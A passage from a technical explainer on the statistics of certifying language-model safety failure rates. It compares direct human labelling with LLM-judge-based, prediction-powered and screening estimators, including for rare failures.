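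Suppose the developer fixes the FPR at 0.07 when it is really 0.05, and collects 100 judge labels for every human label. By the paper's formulas, fixing the rates gives a lower mean squared error than estimating them freely when there are fewer than about 113 human labels. But with about 113 human labels, a test that treated the fixed rates as correct would certify a model with a true failure rate of exactly 25% about 97% of the time.

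The paper has no corresponding theory for intervals estimated from the same labels used in the likelihood. A 75% interval excludes the true rate about one time in four, so a developer who wants to certify models this way should first simulate how often a borderline model would pass.

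## Can human and judge labels be combined so that the judge never hurts?

If people find 15 failures among 100 responses, a combined estimator uses that count as direct evidence about the model and refines the resulting estimate with the judge's labels. The judge-based test doesn't use the count as direct evidence.

### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known combined estimator comes from prediction-powered inference (PPI), a 2023 method for pairing a small set of trusted labels with a large set of machine predictions. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, describe how it works with a judge model. For a failure rate, the steps are:

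1. Run the judge on n_J responses without human labels and compute the flag rate, R̂_J.
2. Run the judge on the n_M human-labelled responses and compute the flag rate there, R̂_C.
3. Subtract R̂_C from R̂_M, the share of failures that people found in the same responses. The difference estimates the judge's bias, with the sign reversed.
4. Add this difference to the flag rate from step 1:

R̂_PPI = R̂_J + (R̂_M − R̂_C).

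If the human-labelled responses are a random sample of the tested model's outputs, the judge flags the same share of responses in both sets on average. R̂_J and R̂_C therefore cancel, and the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is.

Suppose people find 18 failures in 100 responses, one too many to pass the direct test at a tolerance of 0.25. The judge flags 21 of those 100 responses, but only 18.5% of 10,000 others. The labelled sample probably contained more bad responses than usual, and PPI lowers the estimate from 0.18 to 0.185 + (0.18 − 0.21) = 0.155.

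With unlimited judge labels, the variance of this estimate is the variance of the difference between the human and judge labels, divided by n_M. In the running example (R_M = 0.15), the judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05 reduces the variance per label from 0.128 to 0.049, so 100 human labels become as informative as 261 without the judge. But plain PPI can also do worse than ignoring the judge. The judge with a TPR of 0.80 and an FPR of 0.20 raises the variance per label to 0.180, so 100 human labels become only as informative as 71 without the judge.

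### A weight that falls to zero for a useless judge

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, fix this problem by giving the judge's contribution an adjustable weight, λ:

R̂ = R̂_M + λ·(R̂_J − R̂_C).

A weight of 0 gives the direct estimate and a weight of 1 gives plain PPI. The estimate is unbiased for any weight chosen in advance, so the developer can pick the one with the smallest variance. That variance is

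[ R_M(1−R_M) − 2λ·C + λ²·(1 + n_M/n_J)·R_J(1−R_J) ] / n_M,

where C = (TPR − FPR)·R_M(1−R_M) is the covariance between the two kinds of label. It is smallest at

λ* = C / [ (1 + n_M/n_J)·R_J(1−R_J) ].

A useless judge has equal TPR and FPR, so C and λ* are both zero and only the human labels count.

Chen and colleagues show that the best weight, apart from the factor for n_M/n_J, is the share of flagged responses that are truly unsafe minus the share of unflagged responses that are truly unsafe. For the good judge these shares are 77% and 1%, so the weight is 0.76. For the poor judge they are 41% and 4%, so the weight is 0.37. Plain PPI has a larger variance than the human labels alone whenever this weight is below one half.

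In practice, the developer estimates λ from the calibration set. If the judge in the example above caught 17 of the 18 failures and raised four false alarms, the estimated λ is 0.79 and the estimated failure rate is 0.160.

### How many human labels the judge is worth

Putting λ* into the variance formula gives

variance = [R_M(1−R_M)/n_M] · [1 − ρ²·n_J/(n_J + n_M)].

With unlimited judge labels, the second bracket becomes 1 − ρ², so the effective size of the human sample is 1/(1−ρ²) times its actual size. Under the Rogan–Gladen correction used in the judge-based test, the multiple is ρ²/(1−ρ²). This is smaller by exactly 1, and the difference corresponds to the human sample itself.

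The direct estimate and the corrected estimate have uncorrelated errors in large samples. The direct estimate's error depends on how many failures the sample happened to contain, and the corrected estimate's error depends on how the judge happened to label them. The best way to combine the two is to average them in proportion to their precision, with a weight of ρ² on the corrected estimate and 1 − ρ² on the direct one. The precision of this average is the sum of the two precisions. PPI++ computes the average without calculating the TPR or FPR.

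The table shows how many human labels 100 human labels are worth in the running example with unlimited judge labels.

| TPR | FPR | ρ² | Rogan–Gladen | Plain PPI | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 217 | 261 | 317 |
| 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 91 | 134 | 191 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 29 | 71 | 129 |

(Algorithm 1 weights the calibration errors by the tolerance instead of the failure rate, so its figures differ slightly from the Rogan–Gladen column: 202 for the good judge and 27 for the poor one.)

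The benefit is clearest with the poor judge. With 100 human labels and 10,000 judge labels, the judge-based test had a power of 0.42 and the direct test 0.79. If the developer calculates the margin at the tolerance, as in the direct test, a test built on PPI++ has a power of about 0.89, ten percentage points higher than the direct test.

The formula is more than fifty years old. Tenenbein (1970), in *A Double Sampling Scheme for Estimating from Binomial Data with Misclassifications*, studied data in which a cheap, fallible classifier labels every item and an accurate one labels a subset. In the terms used here, his estimator is

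R_J × (share of flagged responses that are unsafe) + (1 − R_J) × (share of unflagged responses that are unsafe),

where the flag rate comes from all the judge's labels and the two shares come from the human-labelled subset. In the example, people confirmed 17 of 21 flags and found one failure among the 79 unflagged responses, which again gives 0.160. Tenenbein's large-sample variance is identical to that of PPI++ with the best weight.

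### The four disagreements again

In an appendix, Feng and colleagues describe a combined test that certifies the model when the PPI++ estimate is below α − z·SE, where SE is the standard error estimated from the same data. The table applies this test to the counts from the four hate-speech runs in which the direct and judge-based tests reached opposite conclusions, assuming 10,000 judge labels. The classifier's true failure rate is 41%.

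| α | Direct estimate | Corrected estimate | λ | Combined estimate | Cut-off | Combined test certifies? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.32 | −0.18 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.16 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.29 | No |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.30 | 0.49 | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.92 | 0.40 | 0.54 | Yes |

All four decisions are correct. In the first run, the combined estimate of 0.21 is still much too low, but its standard error is large enough to prevent certification. Four hand-picked runs can't establish an error rate, though. The second run is also reason for caution, because the judge made no mistakes on 25 labels, so the test put almost all its weight on the judge and computed a standard error of only half a percentage point.

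### Could another method do better?

Chen and colleagues used semiparametric efficiency theory to find the smallest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples. When humans label a random subset of responses, the efficient estimator replaces each judge label with the estimated probability that a response with that label is unsafe, then uses the human labels to correct the remaining error.

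When the judge gives only two labels, PPI++ with the best weight has the same large-sample variance as the efficient estimator, as does joint maximum likelihood without limits on TPR and FPR. Plain PPI is less efficient, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is the least efficient. Chen and colleagues prove that plain PPI has a strictly smaller variance than Rogan–Gladen for every imperfect judge whose TPR exceeds its FPR. If the judge gives graded scores, PPI++ can lose efficiency because it assumes a straight-line relationship between the score and the human label.

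They checked the ranking in simulations with 2,000 items, of which 20, 100 or 200 had human labels. The judges were weak, with accuracies between 60% and 80% on each class. PPI++ and the efficient estimator gave nearly identical 90% intervals, typically 35–55% narrower than those of plain PPI. For judges with 60% accuracy, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times wider than those of PPI++. The intervals from all the corrected methods contained the true value close to 90% of the time or more.

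Chen and colleagues' test on real data used human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. They took three pairs of models with 414 to 494 votes each, kept a random 10% of the votes as human labels, and used GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 as judges. Over 1,000 random splits, the intervals averaged 0.27–0.30 wide for PPI++, the efficient estimator and maximum likelihood, 0.35–0.44 for plain PPI, and 0.76–0.96 for Rogan–Gladen.

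This comparison leaves out the interval from human labels alone. With 41 to 49 votes split about evenly, the ordinary 90% interval has a width of 0.23–0.26, slightly narrower than any of the combined intervals. The judge labels could add little, because the judges' reported error rates imply a ρ² between 0.02 and 0.22. The experiment shows that PPI++ is far better than Rogan–Gladen when the judge is weak, but not that using these judges was worthwhile.

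The lay summary of Chen and colleagues' conference paper is more cautious than the theorem, describing the PPI approach as "often, though not always" more reliable for the same human labelling budget. The theorem applies to large samples and to human labels on a random sample of the tested model's outputs, so failures labelled in tests of earlier models don't qualify.

### A judge no better than the model

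A new frontier model is often at least as capable as the judge evaluating it. Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the tested model, no unbiased method can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many judge labels the developer collects. More generally, they show that the correlation between the judge's score and the true score limits the possible reduction.

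A short argument shows why, for questions with two possible answers. The judge answers each question itself and flags the model's answer if it differs. Its flags are then wrong exactly when its own answers are wrong. If the judge makes at least as many mistakes as the model,

missed failures + false alarms ≥ all failures.

Subtracting the missed failures from both sides leaves

false alarms ≥ failures caught,

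so at most half of the judge's flags are correct. The best weight λ is the share of correct flags minus another share, so it can't exceed one half either. With unlimited judge labels, ρ² equals λ times Youden's index, and Youden's index is at most 1. So ρ² is at most one half, and 1/(1−ρ²) is at most 2. (The argument assumes that the judge is better than chance.)

The theorem implies that, with a judge no better than the model, a combined estimator can at best double the value of the human labels. The limit is stricter for methods that use human labels only for calibration. The Rogan–Gladen correction needs a ρ² above one half to beat direct labelling, so with such a judge it can at best match direct labelling.

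A safety judge grades responses instead of answering the questions itself, so it doesn't have to be safer or more capable than the model it grades. The limit applies when the judge mislabels responses at least as often as the model fails. The poor judge mislabels 20% of responses and the model fails on 15%, so the limit applies, and the actual gain is 1.3. The good judge mislabels only 5%, so the limit doesn't apply and the judge can triple the value of the human labels. If the good judge graded a model that failed 5% of the time, the limit would apply and the gain would fall to 1.8.

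Dorner and colleagues also measured savings on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations. Savings above a factor of two were rare and occurred only when the strongest models of the time judged much weaker ones. Those models are now old, but the theorem depends on how the judge compares with the tested model, so it still applies when both improve.

### What the large-sample results miss

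Angelopoulos and colleagues describe tuned PPI++ as "essentially never worse" than classical inference or plain PPI. The proof that it can't do worse than human labels alone assumes a large sample. In a small sample, the weight it estimates for the judge is noisy, so a useless judge will usually get a weight slightly above or below zero. *No Free Lunch*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines the claim without assuming a large sample.

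The usual formula for regression estimators indicates the size of the problem. If the labels followed a normal distribution and judge labels were unlimited, estimating the weight would multiply the variance by (n_M − 2)/(n_M − 3). The judge would then reduce the variance only if

ρ² > 1/(n_M − 2).

The threshold is about 0.01 with 100 human labels, 0.04 with 25 and 0.13 with 10. These figures are rough because yes-or-no labels aren't normally distributed, but any harm from using the judge is probably minor unless the calibration set is tiny or the judge is nearly useless.

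Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives practical limits based on simulations. The paper introduces evalstats, a software package that reports no PPI results with fewer than 15 human labels and recommends at least 30 per condition. To stabilise the weight, evalstats shrinks it towards a target estimated from the labelled data and includes the weight's own uncertainty in the result. Arawjo measured how many human labels a human-only test would need to match each corrected test, in datasets of 1,000 items:

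| ρ² | Measured gain | Large-sample limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | as low as 1.06 | 1.25 |
| 0.4 | 1.57 on average, at least 1.36 | 1.67 |
| 0.6 | about 2.3 | 2.50 |

Arawjo recommends using a judge with a ρ² of at least 0.4 and advises against using one below 0.2. The 0.4 threshold is lower than the 0.5 that the Rogan–Gladen correction requires because the combined estimator already includes the human labels. The judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.10 is well above 0.4. The poor judge has a ρ² of 0.22, so it is barely worth running.

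For planning, Arawjo uses the same variance formula, turned into an effective number of human labels:

n_M / [1 − ρ²·n_J/(n_J + n_M)].

With the good judge and 100 human labels, this gives 265 for 1,000 judge labels and 311 for 10,000, which is close to the limit of 317. The developer has to assume a value of ρ² before labelling. Like Feng and colleagues, Arawjo wants developers to choose the judge on separate data, and applies this rule even to informal changes to the judge's prompt.

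*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines what happens as the judge gets worse. The Rogan–Gladen correction divides by the estimated Youden's index, so it becomes unstable when that index is near zero. On biology questions answered by Google's Gemma 3 12B, the judge Mistral Large had an estimated index of 0.09, with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.25, so the correction could be dividing by zero or by a number with the wrong sign. PPI++ never divides by the index, and it gives the judge a small weight when the index is low.

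Fiedler simulated comparisons between two models whose accuracies differed by five percentage points. The 95% intervals from PPI++ had close to 95% coverage at every level of judge quality. Giving each model its own calibration set removed much of the bias in the Rogan–Gladen comparison, but the variance could still be too high for that method to compete with PPI++. When the index is low, Fiedler advises treating every estimate from the judge with more caution rather than simply switching to PPI++.

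### Perfect agreement is still dangerous

A method that protects against a loss of precision can still certify an unsafe model. The PPI tests keep the type I error below ζ only in large samples, although Feng and colleagues call it "trivial" to show that they do. With a useless judge, the test in their appendix becomes the direct test with its margin based on the observed failure rate. That test has a type I error of 6.3% in the running example.

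The judge with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0 causes a larger error. For a borderline model, it agrees with people on all 100 labels about 8% of the time. The test then sets λ close to 1, treats the judge as perfect and certifies the model almost every time. Cases where the judge misses one failure add a smaller risk, which brings the type I error to about 13%, about the same as for the judge-based test.

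Arawjo acknowledges that evalstats treats a judge as perfect if it agrees with every human label, and suggests a fix similar to the pseudo-counts of Lee and colleagues. The developer adds two imaginary responses to the labelled set, one missed failure and one false alarm. This lowers the type I error in the example to about 5%. The error was well controlled in Arawjo's simulations, but those compared conditions, such as two prompts. They don't show how a test against a fixed tolerance behaves when the judge looks perfect.

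### Are explicit error rates worth the lost power?

Feng and colleagues found that PPI tests typically had more power than the judge-based test in their experiments. They accept this loss of power "in exchange for interpretability and diagnostic capability". They argue that PPI treats the judge as a black box, while estimated TPR and FPR show developers what kind of mistakes the judge makes and help them choose between judges.

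TPR and FPR show whether a judge misses failures or raises false alarms. λ and ρ² don't show this, and two judges with very different errors can have the same ρ². A developer who sees a low TPR knows to look for the kinds of failure that the judge overlooks. Developers can also use TPR and FPR to predict ρ² for a model with a different failure rate, provided the judge's error rates stay the same.

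But a developer can get these rates without giving up power. The calibration set that PPI++ uses is enough to estimate them, so the developer can certify with the combined estimate and report the TPR and FPR beside it, with intervals for both. Joint maximum likelihood also uses the direct evidence while modelling the judge's errors explicitly, and by the results of Chen and colleagues it is as efficient as PPI++ in large samples.

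Feng and colleagues leave open whether combining PPI with a model of the judge could close the gap to the known-rates test. With yes-or-no labels and no outside information about the judge, the efficiency results rule this out, because PPI++ already reaches the smallest possible large-sample variance. Reducing the variance further requires more human labels, outside knowledge of the judge's error rates, or the judge's confidence scores.

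Explicit rates have one practical advantage over PPI++, which is that a developer can reuse them. PPI++ needs human labels on the outputs of every model it evaluates, while a developer who trusts a judge's TPR and FPR to stay the same can measure them once and apply them to the next model. Fiedler points out that checking this assumption requires human labels on each model's outputs, so a developer who checks it saves fewer labels.

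## What changes when unsafe behaviour is rare?

For serious harms, such as giving dangerous instructions, the highest failure rate a developer would accept may be 1% or much lower. At such rates, a few hundred human-labelled responses contain few failures or none, which makes it hard to estimate the failure rate directly and even harder to calibrate a judge.

### Direct tests with few or no failures

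The smallest possible direct test certifies a model only if people find no failures at all. A borderline model passes with probability (1−α)^n_M, so the developer needs

n_M ≥ ln ζ / ln(1 − α).

Showing with 95% confidence that a model's failure rate is below 1% requires 299 labelled responses with no failures. Showing that it is below 0.1% requires 2,995, and below 0.01% requires 29,956. The number required is close to 3 divided by the tolerated failure rate, because ln 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Equivalently, n responses without a failure give a 95% upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate. This is the rule of three, which *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) credits to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The AdvBench benchmark has 520 adversarial prompts, so a clean result on it shows only, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate on such prompts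 is below 0.57%.

The zero-failure test has low power because a single unsafe response fails even a very safe model. The table gives the exact power for a tolerance of 1%.

| Failures allowed | Human labels | Power if R_M = 0.1% | Power if R_M = 0.2% | Power if R_M = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 473 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 628 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.39 |

A model with an unsafe response rate one-tenth of the tolerance still fails the smallest test, which uses 299 labels and allows no failures, about one time in four. Allowing one failure requires 174 more labels and removes most of that risk, but the developer has to choose the rule before testing. A developer who starts with the smallest test and adds the 174 labels only after finding one failure will certify a borderline model 7.6% of the time.

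Related prompts also weaken the test. Suppose 300 prompts consist of 30 families of ten paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.1 between failures in the same family. In the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for such data, a borderline model passes 12% of the time, compared with 5% if the prompts were independent. Kaur applies the same caution to red-teaming, where people search for failures. If an expert adapts each of a hundred probes to the previous answer, the whole sequence counts as one trial because the probes are not independent.

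### How good a judge has to be at low rates

When the failure rate, the tolerance and the FPR are all small, the condition in Theorem 5.4 of Feng and colleagues simplifies to approximately

(α/R_M)²·(1−TPR)/TPR + FPR/(R_M·TPR²) < 1.

Neither term can be negative, so each must be below 1. For the second term, the FPR must therefore be below R_M·TPR². The judge's false alarm rate on safe responses has to be lower than the model's failure rate, and in practice much lower, because the first term also counts toward the limit of 1.

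The first term limits the judge's miss rate, 1 − TPR, to less than R_M²/(R_M² + α²). When the model's failure rate R_M is far below the tolerance α, this limit is roughly (R_M/α)². The judge can miss up to 20% of failures if the model fails at half the tolerated rate, but only about 1% if it fails at a tenth of that rate. The limit is strict because the test weights errors in the estimated TPR by the tolerance instead of the lower true failure rate.

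The good judge from the running example, which is 95% accurate on both classes, does not satisfy the full theorem when the tolerance is 2% and the true failure rate is 1%. The square of its Youden's index is 0.81, but the theorem requires 4.85. The translated tolerance is 6.8% and the model's expected flag rate is 5.9%, a difference of 0.9 percentage points. With 1,000 human labels, the standard error of the estimated FPR alone is 0.7 points. Even with unlimited judge labels, the judge-based test has a power of only 0.36, compared with 0.79 for the exact direct test. To satisfy the theorem with the same TPR, the judge would need an FPR of about 0.7% or less.

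*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem at Pinterest, where an LLM labels content that may break the site's rules. If one item in a thousand breaks a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all flags false. Dobi and colleagues therefore tune the LLM's prompt to minimise false positives while keeping misses below a set limit.

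Judges in use can fall far short of this standard. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares four judges with human labels on 596 responses. The most accurate, a dedicated classifier, caught 97.4% of harmful responses, but its reported precision and accuracy imply that it also flagged about 16% of safe ones. Its false positive rate could be lower in normal use, because safe responses to jailbreak attempts may be harder to judge than ordinary ones.

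### The limit for combined estimators

In large samples, a poor judge does not make a combined estimator worse, but it may improve it very little. The table shows how much a judge with a TPR of 0.95 multiplies the value of the human labels when the model fails 1% of the time and judge labels are unlimited.

| FPR | Share of flags that are correct | ρ² | Value of each human label |
|---|---|---|---|
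| 0.05 | 16% | 0.14 | 1.17 |
| 0.01 | 49% | 0.46 | 1.85 |
| 0.005 | 66% | 0.62 | 2.6 |
| 0.001 | 91% | 0.86 | 7.1 |

For rare failures, ρ² is approximately the TPR multiplied by the share of flags that are correct. The judge with an FPR of 0.05 tripled the value of the human labels in the running example, but it adds only 17% in this rare-failure case.

The PPI++ test that Feng and colleagues describe also becomes unsafe when the human-labelled set contains no failures. Because the human labels don't vary, the estimated weight on the judge, the estimated failure rate and its standard error are all zero. The test then certifies the model regardless of the judge's results. With 100 human labels and a tolerance of 1%, this happens to 37% of borderline models. Calculating the margin as if the failure rate equalled the tolerance prevents this, because the cut-off for 100 labels is then below zero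 and no model can pass.

### Calibrating on failures from elsewhere

If the model fails 1% of the time, a random sample of 300 responses contains three failures on average. If it fails 0.1% of the time, the sample has a 74% chance of containing none. The estimated TPR is then undefined (zero divided by zero), so Algorithm 1 cannot produce a cut-off.

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) tested LLM scanners that search transcripts of AI agents for flaws in the benchmark. They wanted about 100 confirmed flaws to estimate each scanner's true positive rate. People would have to read about 1,000 transcripts to find that many if 10% had a flaw, and about 100,000 if only 0.1% did.

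A developer can avoid this search by building an enriched calibration set from failures found in red-teaming or in earlier models. The developer can still estimate the FPR from the random sample of the tested model's outputs, since nearly all of them are safe. This design assumes that the judge has the same TPR and FPR in both sets, as Lee and colleagues do when the share of failures changes.

Lee and colleagues checked this in simulations where the two sets had different shares of correct answers. The Rogan–Gladen correction stayed unbiased, but plain PPI did not. For example, when a calibration set has equal numbers of safe and unsafe responses, people and the good judge both call half of them unsafe, so PPI makes no correction. For a model that fails 1% of the time, the PPI estimate is then just the raw flag rate of 5.9%.

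The assumption is least plausible if the stored failures are more blatant than those a well-trained model still produces. *Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of content moderators, includes a statement that excludes disabled children from public schools without using a slur. One of the three models shown let it pass. If most stored failures contain obvious abuse, the estimated TPR will be too high.

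When unsafe behaviour is rare, an error in the TPR roughly multiplies the limit that the test enforces. Suppose a judge has an FPR of 0.1% and catches 95% of stored failures but only 70% of the tested model's failures. A test meant to enforce a 1% limit then enforces about 1.4%. An error in the FPR adds to the limit instead. Overstating the FPR by half a percentage point raises a 1% limit to about 1.5% and more than doubles a 0.4% limit. Dobi and colleagues therefore use most of their validation labels on content that breaks no rule.

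A developer who has a lower limit for the TPR can certify a model without estimating the FPR. False alarms can only raise the flag rate, so R_M is at most R_J/TPR. Mohl and colleagues plan for samples in which the scanner finds nothing. If the scanner catches half of all flaws, they need about 120 transcripts to rule out a flaw rate of 5%. The zero-failure formula gives the same number with α·TPR in place of α.

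The same reasoning works when the judge raises some flags. Suppose it catches 190 of 200 stored failures, which gives a 97.5% lower limit of 0.91 for the TPR. If the tolerance is 1%, a model that fails exactly 1% of the time would have a flag rate of at least 0.91%. The developer can certify a model that has at most 72 flags in 10,000 responses, with a total risk of wrongly certifying it of at most 5%, made up of 2.5% from the TPR limit and 2.5% from the flag count. A model that fails 0.2% of the time gets about 29 flags if the FPR is 0.1%, and passes almost every time. It passes about two times in three if the FPR is 0.5%, and practically never if the FPR is 1%. Too many false alarms therefore make safe models fail the test, but they don't raise the risk of certifying an unsafe one. This holds only if the judge catches new failures at least as often as stored ones.

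### Screening: checking flagged and unflagged responses separately

A developer who doesn't trust that assumption can have people label some or all of the tested model's responses that the judge flags, plus a random sample of those it doesn't. Tenenbein's estimator then weights the share of unsafe responses found in each group by the group's size. In his design, people labelled a random sample of all the items, but screening with the judge first lets the developer choose how many flagged and unflagged responses to label. A poor classifier makes such an estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because a person makes every final decision (*Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, 2023).

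*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) lists the standard ways of dividing labels between groups: equally, in proportion to group size, or by Neyman's rule, which minimises the variance. Neyman's rule gives each group labels in proportion to its size multiplied by the standard deviation of its labels. For a judge, this works out as

flagged checks / unflagged checks = √( TPR·FPR / [(1−TPR)(1−FPR)] ).

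The best way to split checks between flagged and unflagged responses does not depend on how rare failures are. If the judge is equally accurate on safe and unsafe responses, the split should be even. With a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.001, only about 12% of the checks should go to flagged responses, because nearly all of those are known to be unsafe.

The next table applies this to 10,000 responses from a model that fails 1% of the time, with the good judge (TPR 0.95, FPR 0.05) and 1,000 human labels.

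| | Flagged | Unflagged | Standard error of R̂_M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | 590 | 9,410 | |
| Of which unsafe | 95 | 5 | |
| Checks in proportion to size | 59 | 941 | 0.29 points |
| Checks by Neyman's rule | 500 | 500 | 0.14 points |

Without the judge, 1,000 human labels give a standard error of 0.31 points. Proportional checking barely improves on that, in line with the factor of 1.17 above. With the even split, 1,000 labels give about the same precision as 4,900 labels without the judge. Since the judge makes the same mistakes under both methods, the even split's entire advantage over proportional checking comes from the choice of which responses to label.

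The standard error is less reassuring than it looks because it depends on very few missed failures. There is a 77% chance that none of the 500 unflagged responses checked is unsafe, in which case the developer would estimate the judge's TPR as 1. If one is unsafe, it represents about 19 unsafe responses, and the estimated TPR falls to 0.83.

Mohl and colleagues had the same problem. They checked similar numbers of flagged and unflagged transcripts and weighted each by the inverse of its chance of selection. For one scanner, they estimated a true positive rate of 0.74, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 1.00.

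### Certifying a model by screening

Feng and colleagues suggest exact binomial bounds as a future way to handle rare failures. With screening, a developer can apply exact tests by splitting the tolerance into two parts. Suppose the tolerance is 1%, with 0.3% for unsafe responses that the judge flags and 0.7% for those it misses. If the model's failure rate is 1% or more, at least one of these two rates must reach its limit. The developer tests each rate at the 0.05 level and certifies the model only if it passes both tests, which keeps the type I error rate at or below 5%.

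For a model that fails 0.1% of the time and a judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.001, the steps are:

1. Run the judge on 10,000 responses. It flags about 20.
2. Have people check every flagged response. The first part passes if at most 20 are unsafe.
3. Have people check 427 random unflagged responses. The second part passes if none is unsafe.

The test with an LLM judge needs about 447 human labels for a power of 0.98, while the direct test needs 628 for a power of 0.97. The difference in labels is larger when the model fails 0.5% of the time. The direct test then needs about 2,000 labels for a power of 0.80. With 50,000 judge labels and limits of 0.6% and 0.4%, people would check about 1,038 responses (290 flagged and 748 unflagged) for a power of 0.82.

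The developer still has to check at least as many unflagged responses as a zero-failure direct test requires, because the limit on missed failures can't exceed the total tolerance for failures. The judge helps by flagging most failures for people to count, which makes a safe model's unflagged sample much more likely to contain no failures. A worse judge lowers power or adds flagged responses to check, but it doesn't weaken the guarantee.

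If nobody checks the unflagged responses, the evaluation can't guarantee an upper limit on the unsafe rate. Finding 95 unsafe responses among the flags in a sample of 10,000 shows that at least 0.95% of that sample is unsafe. The total is 1% if the judge catches 95% of failures, 1.9% if it catches half and 9.5% if it catches one in ten. Nobody can tell from the flagged responses alone which of these totals is correct. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which uses a model to find rare cases in police crash reports, makes the general point that how people select a validation sample determines which error rates they can estimate from it.

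### Using risk scores and steering the model towards failure

Many judges give a score instead of a yes or no, and a developer can use that score to sample riskier responses more often. Dobi and colleagues draw each item with a known probability that rises with its risk score and number of views, then weight the item by the inverse of that probability. In production, their samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples drawn by views alone.

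Favouring high-scoring items too strongly when sampling can make the estimate less precise. In one simulation, sampling in proportion to the score narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. Sampling in proportion to the fourth power of the score made the interval 2.9 times wider than that narrowed one, even though violations now made up 20% of the sample. A few items with a tiny chance of selection had such large weights that they dominated the estimate.

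Other methods make the model produce more failures. In importance sampling, the developer samples from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then weights each result by its probability under the original distribution divided by its probability under the altered one. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that for most prompts in a jailbreak benchmark, 1,000 such samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 ordinary ones. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) finds that failures concentrate in certain kinds of input, and repeatedly adjusts the sampling towards them. It also includes some samples from the original distribution so that no weight becomes too large. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids training a second distribution by sampling only from the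 original model. Its method periodically shifts effort towards partly written responses whose internal representations suggest that a failure is coming.

These methods reduce the number of responses a developer needs, but they don't correct the labels. If a judge labels the responses, the weighted share of responses it flags estimates R_J, which includes false alarms.

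## What have experiments with real judges found?

Feng and colleagues tried their method on simulated labels, two datasets of toxic comments, and chatbot responses that people had labelled for safety. In each setting they compared the direct test, the judge-based test, the known-rates test, and several tests built on PPI. They used a significance level of 0.05 and repeated every setting 1,000 times with fresh samples.

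The results appear as curves of the two error rates, without a table of power values. With 1,000 repetitions, the estimate of a true 5% type I error rate has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. The curves can therefore show when a test certifies unsafe models 10% of the time, but they can't distinguish a rate of 5% from one of 6%.

| Data | Model under test | What counts as a failure | When the judge-based test beat the direct test |
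|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated labels | None | A simulated "unsafe" label | Only with a high TPR and a low FPR |
| Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive | Qwen2.5-0.5B and Llama-3.2-1B as toxicity classifiers | A wrong classification | With more capable judges, and with less accurate classifiers |
| SafeRLHF | Alpaca-7B | An unsafe response | With reliable judges |

### Simulated judges

For each simulated response, a computer draws a true label that is "unsafe" with probability R_M. It then generates the judge's label by flipping the true label with probability 1 − TPR if the response is unsafe, or FPR if it is safe. Each trial uses the running example's settings (100 human labels, 10,000 judge labels and a tolerance of 0.25), but the true failure rate varies from 0.01 to 0.50.

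Feng and colleagues report that all the tests controlled type I error, that the known-rates test always had the most power, and that the PPI tests typically had more power than the judge-based test. However, they note in an appendix that some PPI variants do no better than the judge-based test when the judge has a high TPR and a low FPR.

That exception is odd, because the theory favours PPI for good judges too. For the judge with a TPR of 0.95 and an FPR of 0.05, and a model that fails 20% of the time, the normal approximation gives a power of 0.30 for the direct test, 0.64 for the judge-based test, 0.72 for plain PPI and 0.77 for PPI++. One variant in the experiments adds a ridge penalty that pulls the judge's weight towards zero. It sets the penalty's strength by splitting the human labels into two halves and checking each against the other. With so few labels, the penalty could easily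 be too strong and waste part of a good judge's information, which may explain the exception.

In the simulation with a fixed TPR of 0.95 and a rising FPR, the highest FPR is listed as 0.75 in the caption but 0.70 in parts of the text. The discrepancy makes little difference to the power, which is 0.13 at an FPR of 0.75 and 0.15 at 0.70 for a model that fails 15% of the time.

Simulated labels satisfy the theorems' assumptions by construction, so these runs check the normal approximation for the chosen judges. They can't show whether a real judge errs at random with two fixed rates, one for each true label.

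### Toxicity classifiers and chatbot responses

For Jigsaw and Hate Speech Offensive, a small language model classifies each text, and the judge flags the classifications it disagrees with. The judge's prompt includes the classifier's label but describes it as possibly wrong. The main judge is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and an appendix adds Mistral-7B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

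For SafeRLHF, the same four judges classify Alpaca-7B's responses as safe or unsafe. The prompt lists 19 kinds of harm and defines a response as unsafe only if it actively provides, encourages or justifies one of them.

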